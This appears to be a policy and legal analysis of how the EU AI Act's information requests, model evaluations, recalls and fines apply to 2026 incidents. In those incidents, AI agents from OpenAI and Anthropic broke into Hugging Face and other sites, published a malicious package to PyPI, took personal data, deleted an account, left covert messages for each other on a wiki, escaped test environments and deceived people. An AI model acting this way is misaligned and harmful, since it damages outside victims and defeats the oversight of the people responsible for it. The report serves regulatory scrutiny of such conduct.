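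The PyPI case is an exception because Mythos 5 released malicious code to the public through a registry that developers everywhere use. Hugging Face, by contrast, found no tampering with its public models or software. The consequences of the PyPI release were small because nobody had previously registered the package's name and PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. If the Commission bases its case on foreseeable harm, the release may be some of its best evidence.

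Anthropic's models also did clearer harm to individuals. Opus 4.7 took the email addresses and conversations of people who had no connection with AI testing, and it deleted an account, whereas the customer content that OpenAI's agents reached seems to have been related to AI tests. Anthropic's case could therefore fall under two of the Act's categories of serious incident, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property, although one deleted account may not be enough for the property category.

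### Effects in the EU

The public does not know whether any of Anthropic's victims were in the EU. Anthropic has not published the countries of the organisations or of the 433 users, and the only public bodies it has mentioned are American. Hugging Face, at least, is a known victim and has an office in Paris.

The AI Office could settle this by asking. The answer would matter more in Anthropic's case, because a small company's importance to the EU market depends heavily on where it and its users are. A disruption at Hugging Face, by contrast, would affect European businesses wherever its servers were. If Opus 4.7's target turned out to be European, the Commission could point to actual harm to people in the EU and would rely less on what might have happened.

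### How fast each company disclosed

| | Attack on Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three cases | Anthropic's fourth case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | April or later | January |
| Company learned of it | 20 July | 23–24 July | August or early September |
| Company contacted the victims | 20 July | 27 July, but had not reached one by 30 July | By 9 September |
| Company told the public | 21 July | 30 July | 9 September |

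OpenAI went public a day after linking itself to the Hugging Face break-in, while Anthropic took about a week to disclose its incidents. But OpenAI had little choice, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was looking for the culprit, whereas nobody else had noticed Anthropic's incidents. A regulator that depends on companies to report their own accidents has reason to reward such disclosures and to avoid making the company that searched hardest look like the worst offender.

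Anthropic's weakness is how long it took to start looking for incidents. Discovering one late does not in itself break the code's deadlines, but signatories also promise to look for them, and Anthropic had the January transcript for more than six months before anyone recognised what it contained.

For the first three cases, a five-day deadline would have ended on 28 or 29 July. The Commission official reportedly said that Anthropic informed the Commission before going public, which would mean by 30 July. If so, the notice could have been on time or a day or two late.

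The fourth case may expose Anthropic to more legal risk than its modest harm suggests. Anthropic found it in August at the earliest, so any report to the AI Office was probably due after 2 August, by which time the Commission could impose fines.

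## August 2026: the Commission gains power to demand, test, restrict and fine

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could ask OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents but could not make them answer. Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that from August, requests for information "and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory", according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

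The Commission can use its new powers on its own initiative. Others can also prompt it to act in three ways, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. National market surveillance authorities can ask the Commission to act if they need help with their work. The Scientific Panel can send an alert, after which the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider. A company attacked by a model has no such right unless it also builds products on that model. An attacked company could try complaining to a national authority, but it is unclear whether such a complaint can be about a model or only about a finished AI system.

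The AI Act leaves much of the procedure to a second law, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission adopted it on 20 July, the day OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out who was behind the attack. But a draft had been public since March, so the regulation was not a reaction to the summer's incidents. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

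### Asking for information

Requests for information are the Commission's mildest compulsory tool. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission ask a provider for documentation the Act already requires the provider to keep, and for any other information needed to assess compliance. The Commission does not have to suspect a breach first. It can also ask on behalf of the Scientific Panel, if the panel gives good reasons and needs the information for its work.

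A request under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A letter without these elements is not an Article 91 request, even if it contains the same questions.

There is no standard deadline. The implementing regulation requires the Commission to weigh the company's interests against the need for speed when it sets one. The company can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes.

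The AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before it sends a request, though the Act does not define what this involves. Talking first can save time, since officials may not know which records exist. But a formal request has an advantage even when the company is already cooperating, because a misleading answer can lead to a fine. It is less clear whether a misleading remark in a voluntary conversation could lead to one.

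The company remains responsible for its answers even if its lawyers supply them. This could matter for incidents like those of the summer, where the evidence is spread over an enormous number of records. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in. An answer to the AI Office with a similar gap would be incomplete, but the Commission could fine the company only if the gap was intentional or negligent.

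Articles 91 to 93 give officials no power to enter a company's offices, seize its records or question its staff. The Commission therefore depends on what the company hands over. It can compare this with information from others, such as Hugging Face or METR, but it can send compulsory requests only to providers of general-purpose models.

A company might also object that a question falls outside the Act, for instance because the question concerns a model still in research. If the company refuses to answer, it risks a fine and would probably have to argue the point in court. The company would be safer answering and stating in the same letter that it does not accept that the Act applies.

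### Testing a model

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board. It can check whether a provider complies if the information from earlier requests is insufficient. For models with systemic risk, it can also investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the Scientific Panel. This second kind of evaluation doesn't require an earlier request, and the words "in particular" suggest that it doesn't require an alert either. So the AI Office would not have to wait for OpenAI's or Anthropic's answers before testing one of their models for systemic risks.

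Here too the office may start with a structured dialogue. In this case the Act lists the subjects for that dialogue, which include the company's internal testing and its safeguards against systemic risks, both close to what went wrong in July.

The AI Act mentions access through APIs (interfaces that other software can call) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The implementing regulation is much more specific. The Commission can demand:

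- the model's weights and source code;
- access to the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while using the model;
- all the levels of access that the company's own employees have.

The Commission must issue a decision that specifies the access it requires and the deadline. The access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, and the company may not impose technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation.

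When this list was a draft, CCIA Europe (2026), an association of technology companies, called the access disproportionate and warned that it could expose trade secrets. It wanted API access to be the preferred method and access to the model in general to be a last resort. Uuk (2026) took the opposite view on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, arguing in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that some risks do not show up through an API. He cited METR's warning that its set-up for testing OpenAI's o3 model could not reliably detect a model underperforming on purpose.

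Uuk asked for an explicit right to test models both with and without their safeguards. The Hugging Face attack supports this request. GPT-5.6 Sol took part with reduced safeguards, so an evaluation of the customer version could miss the behaviour that did the damage. The final text does not state this right explicitly, but the same levels of access as employees should include the versions employees use for testing.

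CCIA Europe has a better case on logging. The Commission can require a company to switch off logs that would record the Commission's access to the model. Uuk welcomed this because a company that can watch the tests might adapt the model to them. CCIA Europe replied that logs are a basic security measure and that Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity. Its argument looks stronger after July, when OpenAI concluded that it needed more monitoring of its cyber tests. An official who tested a model's hacking abilities with the logs off would take a similar risk. The final regulation allows logs to be switched off only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, so the logs that would reveal an escape could stay on.

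The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose them through an open call, through public procurement or directly from the Scientific Panel. It must consider their contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, and the experts must declare their interests. CCIA Europe had complained that companies could not formally object to an expert, and the final text lets them submit reasoned observations. Few people are qualified to test the most advanced models, and many of those who are have probably worked with the companies that make them, so disputes over independence seem likely.

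An evaluation would show the Commission what a model can do and perhaps how readily it ignores limits. But the Commission would have to ask the companies why, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June, or why Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about the internet connection.

### Ordering changes or accepting commitments

Article 93 is about making a provider act. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may, where necessary and appropriate, request that a provider:

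- take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- implement mitigation measures, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The Act calls these requests, but they work as orders, because a company that does not comply can be fined.

The first item lists Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but surprisingly not Article 55, which sets duties on systemic risks and serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute and *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) both describe the power as covering providers' obligations in general, but the wording is narrower.

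If the Commission wanted OpenAI to build safer test environments, it would have to evaluate a model and find serious concern before it could order mitigation. It could not simply order the company to comply with Article 55. It might use the duty to cooperate in Article 53 to insist on a missing document, but that duty is a weak basis for making a company redesign its tests.

The only written condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model is that the measure be necessary and appropriate. On paper, the Commission can therefore take a model off the market without an evaluation, although it needs one to order a smaller fix. The general requirement of proportionality should prevent most such odd results. The Commission presents these powers as exceptional. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it could use them "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, 2026,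 *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

These powers are also poorly suited to the summer's incidents. OpenAI never sold its research model, so the Commission cannot remove it from the market. The Commission could restrict GPT-5.6 Sol, but this would hurt European businesses that built products on it and would not by itself make OpenAI's internal tests safer. The threat may still be useful in negotiations, since losing access to EU customers could cost either company far more than a fine.

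Companies have a right to be heard before the Commission orders a measure. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces the provision, which applies the procedural rights in the EU's general market surveillance law. Under that law, a company gets at least 10 working days to respond, except in urgent cases.

The Commission can instead settle with a provider. Before the AI Office requests a measure, it may hold a structured dialogue in which a provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce that risk. The Commission can then make the commitments binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behaviour, without a formal finding that it broke the law.

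Commitments look like the most practical outcome for the Hugging Face case. If OpenAI offered commitments covering the changes it has already announced, the Commission could make them enforceable without first evaluating a model or settling how far the Act covers research. But that would leave the legal question open for the next incident. Article 101 also doesn't list a broken commitment as a separate ground for a fine, although the implementing regulation allows the Commission to reopen a closed case if a company breaks its commitments.

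### Urgent measures before any proceedings

Under Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, the Commission can order interim measures against a provider before it opens proceedings. These can include a ban on making a model available on the market. The Commission can act this way only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it makes a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight.

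CCIA Europe argued that the Commission had no right to give itself this power. It wrote that the AI Act and the law on market surveillance provide for such measures only against AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot extend the law it implements. It also objected that the draft gave companies no right to be heard before an interim measure. The Future of Life Institute strongly supported the power, because harm from a faulty model can spread quickly to everyone who builds on it. Uuk wanted the Commission to be able to use it even after proceedings had begun.

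The Commission kept the power, still limited to the time before proceedings. CCIA Europe's legal objection is serious. The articles on which the regulation rests allow the Commission to set "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine, but a ban on selling a model goes beyond that. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that the regulation mostly lets it act faster. The first company to face an interim measure will probably ask the EU's courts to decide.

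Article 101 does not mention interim measures either, so it is uncertain what penalty a company would face for ignoring one. The Commission would have had little reason to order one in August, because both companies had already halted the tests concerned.

### Opening formal proceedings

The Commission opens formal proceedings when it is considering a fine. Article 5(1) of the implementing regulation describes their purpose as "the possible adoption of decisions" under Article 101. The Commission is not obliged to open proceedings, however strong the evidence.

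Article 5(2) confirms that the Commission can send requests, evaluate models and order measures before opening proceedings, so opening them gives it no extra investigative powers. Once proceedings are open, the matter concerns specific conduct by a specific company and must end in a decision. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it has to close the proceedings formally. It can reopen them later, for example if the company supplied misleading information or the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. The regulation sets no deadline for any of these steps.

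Before it fines a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings, which set out the case against it. The company then has at least 21 days to respond in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes of evidence. The draft had set the minimum at 14 days, while CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. Three weeks is short for incidents like these, since Anthropic took almost seven weeks from its first discovery to complete the longer assessment that changed its explanation. But a company can ask for an extension, and by this stage it should know its own incident well.

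The company can also see the Commission's file, but only after receiving the preliminary findings. It gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts redacted. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see unredacted documents, under strict terms, and they may not share the contents with the company. Access does not cover the Commission's internal documents or its correspondence with other authorities.

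These rules also protect other companies whose information is in the file. A file on the Hugging Face attack might contain Hugging Face's security logs or technical details from one of OpenAI's competitors. But anyone who volunteers documents to the Commission in proceedings agrees that the accused company may get access to them under these rules, which could make some victims hesitate to share them.

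The public has no comparable right. Uuk pointed out that the draft did not require the Commission to publish evaluation results or report on the status of proceedings, and the final regulation doesn't either. Outsiders may therefore have to rely on what officials and companies choose to disclose.

### Fines

The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four grounds for a fine. The provider must have done one of the following, intentionally or negligently:

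- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failed to comply with a request under Article 91, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a measure under Article 93;
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to providers with a turnover below €500 million.

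The same maximum fine applies to all four grounds, so a misleading answer to the AI Office could in principle cost a company as much as a breach of Article 55. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that ignore requests for information or refuse access to a model. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows that this limit comes from Article 99(5), which instead covers misleading information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify products.

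Negligence is easier to prove than intent, and both companies have published material that could help the Commission prove negligence. For example, OpenAI described restarting its cyber tests on 7 July, and Anthropic described the unchecked internet connection. The Commission would still have to show that these mistakes infringed a duty under the Act.

When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments made under Article 93 or a code of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

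The Act also mentions "periodic penalty payments", which in other EU laws are sums that grow until a company complies. Uuk noted in April that neither the Act nor the draft regulation explained when the Commission could impose them or how high they could be, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act have express rules for them. The final regulation still only mentions them. For now, the Commission may have no reliable way to keep increasing the pressure on a company that delays its answers, beyond threatening a single fine.

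### The largest possible fine for OpenAI

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). If the Commission fined OpenAI before the end of 2026, the preceding financial year would be 2025, so the calculation would be:

3% × $13.07 billion ≈ $392 million

The actual limit would be in euros and would depend on the exchange rate and on how the Commission calculates turnover. That turnover would include sales outside the EU, because the Act refers to worldwide turnover. Article 101 does not settle whether a company with several infringements could be fined the maximum more than once.

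The maximum fine of $392 million equals about four days of OpenAI's spending, based on the $34 billion a year reported in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). The actual fine would probably be lower, since OpenAI reported the attack itself and the Commission reserves the maximum for the worst cases in other fields.

News reports often give a company's annualised revenue, which projects the revenue of a recent month or so over a whole year. This is the wrong base for a fine, because Article 101 refers to actual turnover in a year that has already ended. The difference is large for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that the company expected its annualised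 revenue to exceed $50 billion by the end of July 2026.

| Anthropic's revenue | Amount | 3% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Financial year 2025 | Nearly $4.6 billion | About $138 million |
| Annualised, expected for the end of July 2026 | Over $50 billion | Over $1.5 billion |

The first row gives the maximum for a fine in 2026. Anyone who used the second would overstate it about elevenfold.

The maximum will rise quickly, however. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first six months of 2026, and 3% of that is already $489 million. If the preceding year means the year before the Commission's decision, as it does in EU competition law, a fine in 2027 would have a far higher ceiling than one in 2026 for the same conduct. A growing company would therefore have a financial reason to want a quick decision, while the Commission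 could wait without lowering the maximum fine.

### The five-year limit

The Commission has five years from the conduct to fine a company. If the conduct continues or the company repeats it, the five years start on the day it ends. Requests for information, requests for access to a model, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings all restart the period. CCIA Europe had asked that such steps only pause the period. The outer limit is ten years, plus any time the case spends before the Court of Justice.

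For conduct that ended on 13 July 2026, when the agents' recorded activity at Hugging Face stopped, the Commission would at first have until July 2031. A request for information about that conduct in October 2026 would extend the deadline to October 2031, and further steps could extend it to July 2036 at the latest. A failure to report an incident might count as continuing until the company reports it, and the period would then start later.

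### Where a request for information stands

The information requests that OpenAI and Anthropic received in 2026 are the mildest of the Commission's compulsory measures. They go further than voluntary conversations but not as far as evaluations, orders or formal proceedings.

| | Request for information | Formal proceedings |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 91 of the AI Act | Article 5(1) of the implementing regulation |
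| Purpose | To assess whether a provider complies | To decide whether to fine a provider for specific conduct |
| What the company must do | Answer by the deadline | Nothing new, but it can respond to preliminary findings |
| Access to the Commission's file | No | Yes, after the preliminary findings |
| Formal ending | None required | A fine or a decision to close |

A request does not imply that the company has done anything wrong. The Commission also does not have to take the steps in order. It could stop after receiving satisfactory answers, or open proceedings based on the answers without testing a model.

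If OpenAI or Anthropic negligently gave an incomplete answer to a request, the Commission could open proceedings and fine the company for that answer alone, without first proving that the original incident breached the Act.

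## Late August and September 2026: the first requests and a run of new incidents

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's new powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, writes that the request was titled "Simple request for information" but was not as simple as it sounded. The public learned of the requests two days later from an interview with Virkkunen in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

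The title may have a legal meaning. In EU competition law, a company can be fined for giving a misleading answer to a "simple request" but not for ignoring it. To force a reply, the Commission has to follow up with a formal decision. Euractiv describes a similar process under the AI Act. It says the Commission can send a second request if a company does not answer, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one. Article 101 does not require a second request before a fine, so the Commission seems to have chosen a gentler procedure than the Act requires.

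### What the AI Office asked

The questions covered two subjects. The first was safety and security, on which the Commission approached some developers of what Virkkunen called "the most advanced" models. It wanted to know how they protect their models and the buildings and machines that house them. Virkkunen said the main point was to prevent people or AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked:

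- how much access developers give to outside experts who evaluate their models;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

These questions only partly fit the summer's incidents. Nobody stole a model in July, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, not serving customers. Virkkunen did not mention any question about how companies isolate their test environments or who monitors tests as they run, where both OpenAI and Anthropic had failed. The question about theft by AI comes closest, because a barrier that stops a model from copying itself out of a company's network might also stop an agent from leaving a test environment.

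The second subject was copyright and transparency. Euractiv had found that many providers had not published the required summary of their training data, giving only sketchy information or none. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv put their number at more than 30.

The AI Office also opened new ways to contact it. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. The whistleblower tool could matter most for incidents like OpenAI's, where some staff saw warning signs weeks before anyone outside the company knew.

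### Which request went to more than 30 companies

Nearly every report on the August requests mentions more than 30 companies, but the reports disagree about what the Commission asked those companies. Euractiv connects this number only with questions about copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) does the same, but it restates Euractiv's article, so it isn't independent evidence.

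Other reports link the figure to both subjects. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, cites a Commission spokesman as saying that the requests to more than 30 companies concerned safety, security and model training. According to an AFP report in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), the Commission again gave the figure of more than 30 on 1 September, and Regnier said the questionnaires were mostly about safety and copyright.

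An October Reuters report, carried by Dunya News as *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), gives a third version. It links the 30 companies to safety and security and says the Commission asked about transparency and copyright only afterwards.

The first two versions are compatible if "more than 30" is the total number of companies. The spokesman gave one number for two subjects, so it is unclear how many companies got each set of questions. According to Mätzler, the requests went to providers of general-purpose models, and providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. This division makes legal sense because the security duties in Article 55 apply only to models with systemic risk, which far fewer companies have.

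The Reuters version is harder to accept. Euractiv reported the copyright requests on 26 August, so they cannot have come more than two days after the others, unless Reuters meant a further round. Reuters also gives the maximum fine as 7% of turnover, but that limit applies to AI practices that the Act bans, and the limit for general-purpose models is 3%. More than 30 companies therefore probably got questions about copyright and transparency, and a smaller number got questions about safety and security.

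### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them

The Commission refused to name any of the recipients. Virkkunen wrote on LinkedIn that they were located across the world and later confirmed to Reuters that they included Chinese companies. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the French company Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately.

When journalists asked on 1 September about the summer's incidents, Regnier said only that the Commission took them very seriously and was in close contact with the companies. *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, an article that draws on the Italian news agency ANSA, adds that the Commission confirmed recent contacts with OpenAI and Anthropic about the cybersecurity risks of their models but did not disclose whether either had received a formal request.

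The best evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic had not received the security request is Virkkunen's explanation of how the Commission chose the recipients. She told Euractiv that the request did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them for months. Cornelißen cites an Agence Europe report that the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal exchange with the AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic already were. This also fits the AI Office's stated practice, since the European Commission called technical dialogues with providers "a first tool of choice" in its guidance on the new powers.

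There is some evidence on the other side. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received the additional questions, and doesn't mention any exceptions. But a lawyer who has seen his own clients' letters may not know which other companies got none. More evidence comes from October, when Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The subjects she listed, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), were security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used. Those are almost exactly the subjects of the August request. Either the two companies later got much the same questions as everyone else, or she was talking about letters they had already received in August.

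The evidence slightly favours the first explanation. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent formal requests to the two companies after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. That suggests informal exchanges came first, but it doesn't show when they ended. Either company could also have received the copyright request without the security one if it had not published a proper summary of its training data.

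According to Virkkunen, a company could avoid a request by already talking to the AI Office. If OpenAI and Anthropic were missing from the August list, their absence would therefore not mean that the Commission was less worried about them.

### OpenAI's agents and the wiki in Graz

On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the DseWiki, a wiki in Graz, Austria, to leave each other messages, as other agents had done in OpenAI's package store. According to *La Comisión Europea exige a los proveedores de IA mayor control*, an AFP report in El Financiero, researchers revealed the incident, in which thousands of agents disobeyed their instructions and took control of the site in May. OpenAI faced accusations of keeping the incident secret for months.

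Which description is right matters because the Code of Practice requires a report within five days of a "serious cybersecurity breach". Taking control of the site away from its owners would clearly count as one, but posting messages on a site that anyone can edit is a nuisance that might not.

The wiki is also the first known victim that is definitely in the EU. AFP calls the site German and Cornelißen places it in Austria, but both countries are member states. The Commission could use the wiki as an example of actual harm in the EU, but it would be a poor example of systemic risk because a disruption to one wiki for software developers would hardly affect the EU market.

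On 7 September, the Commission confirmed to Reuters that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki. (OpenAI had sent a separate notice about Hugging Face, which El Financiero confuses with the wiki in one sentence.) Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. Cornelißen considers the timing important because The Next Web had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the incident weeks before they confirmed it publicly.

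If the leaders knew by the middle of August and the incident was a serious breach, OpenAI's five-day reporting deadline passed before the public heard anything. A late report would also be riskier for OpenAI than one in July, because the Commission could now impose fines. Regnier said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned. The code lets companies submit the root cause analysis later, though OpenAI might answer that precision takes time.

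### RubyGems and other targets

On 11 September researchers published an account of another attack by OpenAI's agents that had also taken place in May, on RubyGems. RubyGems is the public registry from which programmers install Ruby packages, the equivalent of Python's PyPI. The same day, AFP mentioned reports that OpenAI's agents had attacked about ten other websites.

| Target of OpenAI's agents | Date of the incident | Who made it public first |
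|---|---|---|
| The wiki in Graz | May | Researchers, in early September |
| RubyGems | May | Researchers, on 11 September |
| Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face, on 16 July |

OpenAI was not the first to publicly disclose any of these cases, which is a problem for a law that relies on companies to report their own incidents. The two May cases also make the Hugging Face attack look less like an isolated accident, although it is unclear how much OpenAI's staff knew about either at the time.

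Government websites were affected too. Bot Mutiny's list of incidents involving OpenAI's agents includes access to a portal of Medicare, a public health insurance scheme. In October Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude had taken unintended actions on US agencies' websites. These incidents probably added to the political pressure in Brussels, but incidents on government websites outside the EU do little to support a legal case that depends on effects inside it.

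Borak mentions a hacking incident involving a Meta model, and AFP reported that the Chinese company Alibaba had experienced incidents similar to OpenAI's. These incidents gave the Commission a reason to question the whole industry, as it had started to do in August, not just the two companies with the best-known cases.

### The Commission threatens to recall models

Regnier responded to the reports about OpenAI at the Commission's daily press briefing on 11 September. He said it was "high time" for AI providers to "get their house in order" and bring their advanced models under control. He added that under the AI Act the Commission could evaluate models, ask companies to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

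Regnier also exaggerated when he said that the AI Act was "fully enforced" and no longer just rules on paper. The Digital Omnibus had postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028. Even for general-purpose models, the only compulsory step the Commission had announced by then was the requests for information, with no evaluation, order or fine.

The Commission also declined to discuss which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU, according to a report by the German technology site heise that Cornelißen cites. Availability matters because the Commission can only recall a model that is on the EU market.

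Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable. He advises companies that build on these models to treat the models' availability in the EU as a separate business risk, and to design their software so they can easily switch to another model. If many customers follow this advice, OpenAI and Anthropic could lose European business more easily, even if the Commission never restricts a model.

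### ENISA tests Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

The day before Regnier's statement, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5. AFP reported that the access followed months of talks, and that Anthropic had at first reserved the model for selected organisations in English-speaking countries. Cornelißen adds that ENISA also had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both models.

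Mythos 5 had published the malicious package on PyPI that summer, and a model from the Astra family had been involved in the July incident on OpenAI's research network. ENISA could therefore check some of what the companies had reported about their models' abilities. Until then, the public knew about those abilities mainly from the companies themselves.

ENISA's testing is separate from an AI Office evaluation under Article 92. ENISA negotiated its access to Mythos 5, whereas the AI Office can demand access and seek a fine if a company refuses. A company that grants access voluntarily can also set conditions more easily. For example, it could offer only the version with customer safeguards, which would reveal less about the summer's incidents. ENISA's tests could still help the AI Office decide whether it needs its own evaluation and what to look for.

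### Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI

In her annual State of the Union address to the European Parliament on 16 September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier (the most advanced) AI models because of their potential to cause disruption. According to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026), she also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries.

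This went further than anything the AI Office had asked for in August. Those requests concerned how companies manage the risks of the models they build, while von der Leyen was questioning how fast they should build them. The AI Act gives the Commission no general power to slow development across the industry. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a model's risks or keep the model off the EU market, which might persuade that company to take more time.

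Members of the European Parliament gave her proposal a mixed reception. Sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe, as Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reported. The objection is strong for training, since OpenAI and Anthropic could keep developing models in the United States even if they delayed releasing them in the EU. Canada and the United Kingdom could add to the pressure on both companies, but the United States and China, where companies build the most capable models, would also have to agree to a common pace.

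## October 2026: what the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic

By early October, Virkkunen was citing the summer's incidents in defence of the AI Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a POLITICO report on her speech at the RAID Conference, where she pointed to AI agents that had escaped their environment, inserted malicious code and deceived people. She promised that the EU would keep enforcing its rules. News that the Commission had formally questioned OpenAI and Anthropic broke on 9 October and spread widely from 14 October.

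### 9 October: dpa names the two companies

On Friday 9 October, the German news agency dpa reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), from the agency's financial service, seems to be the first report to name both companies. It appeared five days before the Dublin speech that later accounts treat as the first disclosure of the requests. The AI Office must therefore have sent the requests by 9 October, and the companies may have received them in September.

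Virkkunen gave Reuters an interview the same day. According to the version in Dunya News, the Commission had not identified the companies it had contacted, and she was still assessing their answers. Reuters was writing about the August requests to more than 30 companies, so both reports can be right if the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic were separate.

In the interview, she rejected technology companies' complaints that the EU's rules were already out of date. She argued that lawmakers had prepared for new developments by requiring companies to assess risks, involve outside experts and keep monitoring their models. The AI Office's requests cover mostly the same topics, so the answers will partly test her argument. If OpenAI and Anthropic did all of this and their agents still attacked outsiders, the requirements may be too weak. If they skipped some of it, the problem may be compliance rather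 than the rules.

Also on 9 October, Anthropic published its report on Claude's unintended actions, some of them on US government websites. The AI Office had probably sent its requests by then, so it is unlikely to have asked about those cases specifically. It could still get answers about them if it worded its questions broadly or follows up later.

### The Scientific Panel's special meeting

Virkkunen also opened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel that Friday. The European Commission lists the meeting's subjects as loss-of-control incidents, the monitorability of models and recursive self-improvement. Monitorability is how well people can follow what a model is doing, for instance by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build more capable AI.

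The panel's next regular meeting was more than six weeks away, on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the November meeting as the first in person, so the October meeting must have been online. Calling an extra meeting suggests that the Commission wanted advice on these subjects quickly.

Monitorability matters in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI's main new safeguard is reading its models' reasoning. That safeguard would weaken if newer models revealed less of what they were doing. An official deciding whether to accept the companies' fixes would need independent advice on how long such monitoring will keep working.

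According to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report, the panel's experts warned Virkkunen that leading companies were investing in ever more powerful models while their cybersecurity and safety practices were inadequate. This raised the concern that many incidents might go unreported. The experts also said that more capable models tend to drift further from what their designers intended.

The summer's events support the concern about unreported incidents, because outsiders exposed some of OpenAI's incidents, and two victims of Anthropic's incidents had noticed nothing. These events do not show how many incidents go unreported, and the panel does not seem to have given a number.

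The claim about drift is harder to assess. It fits the summer's cases, where very capable models went well beyond their tasks. But in Anthropic's simulations, its newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, so better training can at least sometimes reverse the trend. The evidence behind the experts' claim is not public: the members have signed confidentiality declarations, and the Commission's description of the meeting lists only the topics discussed.

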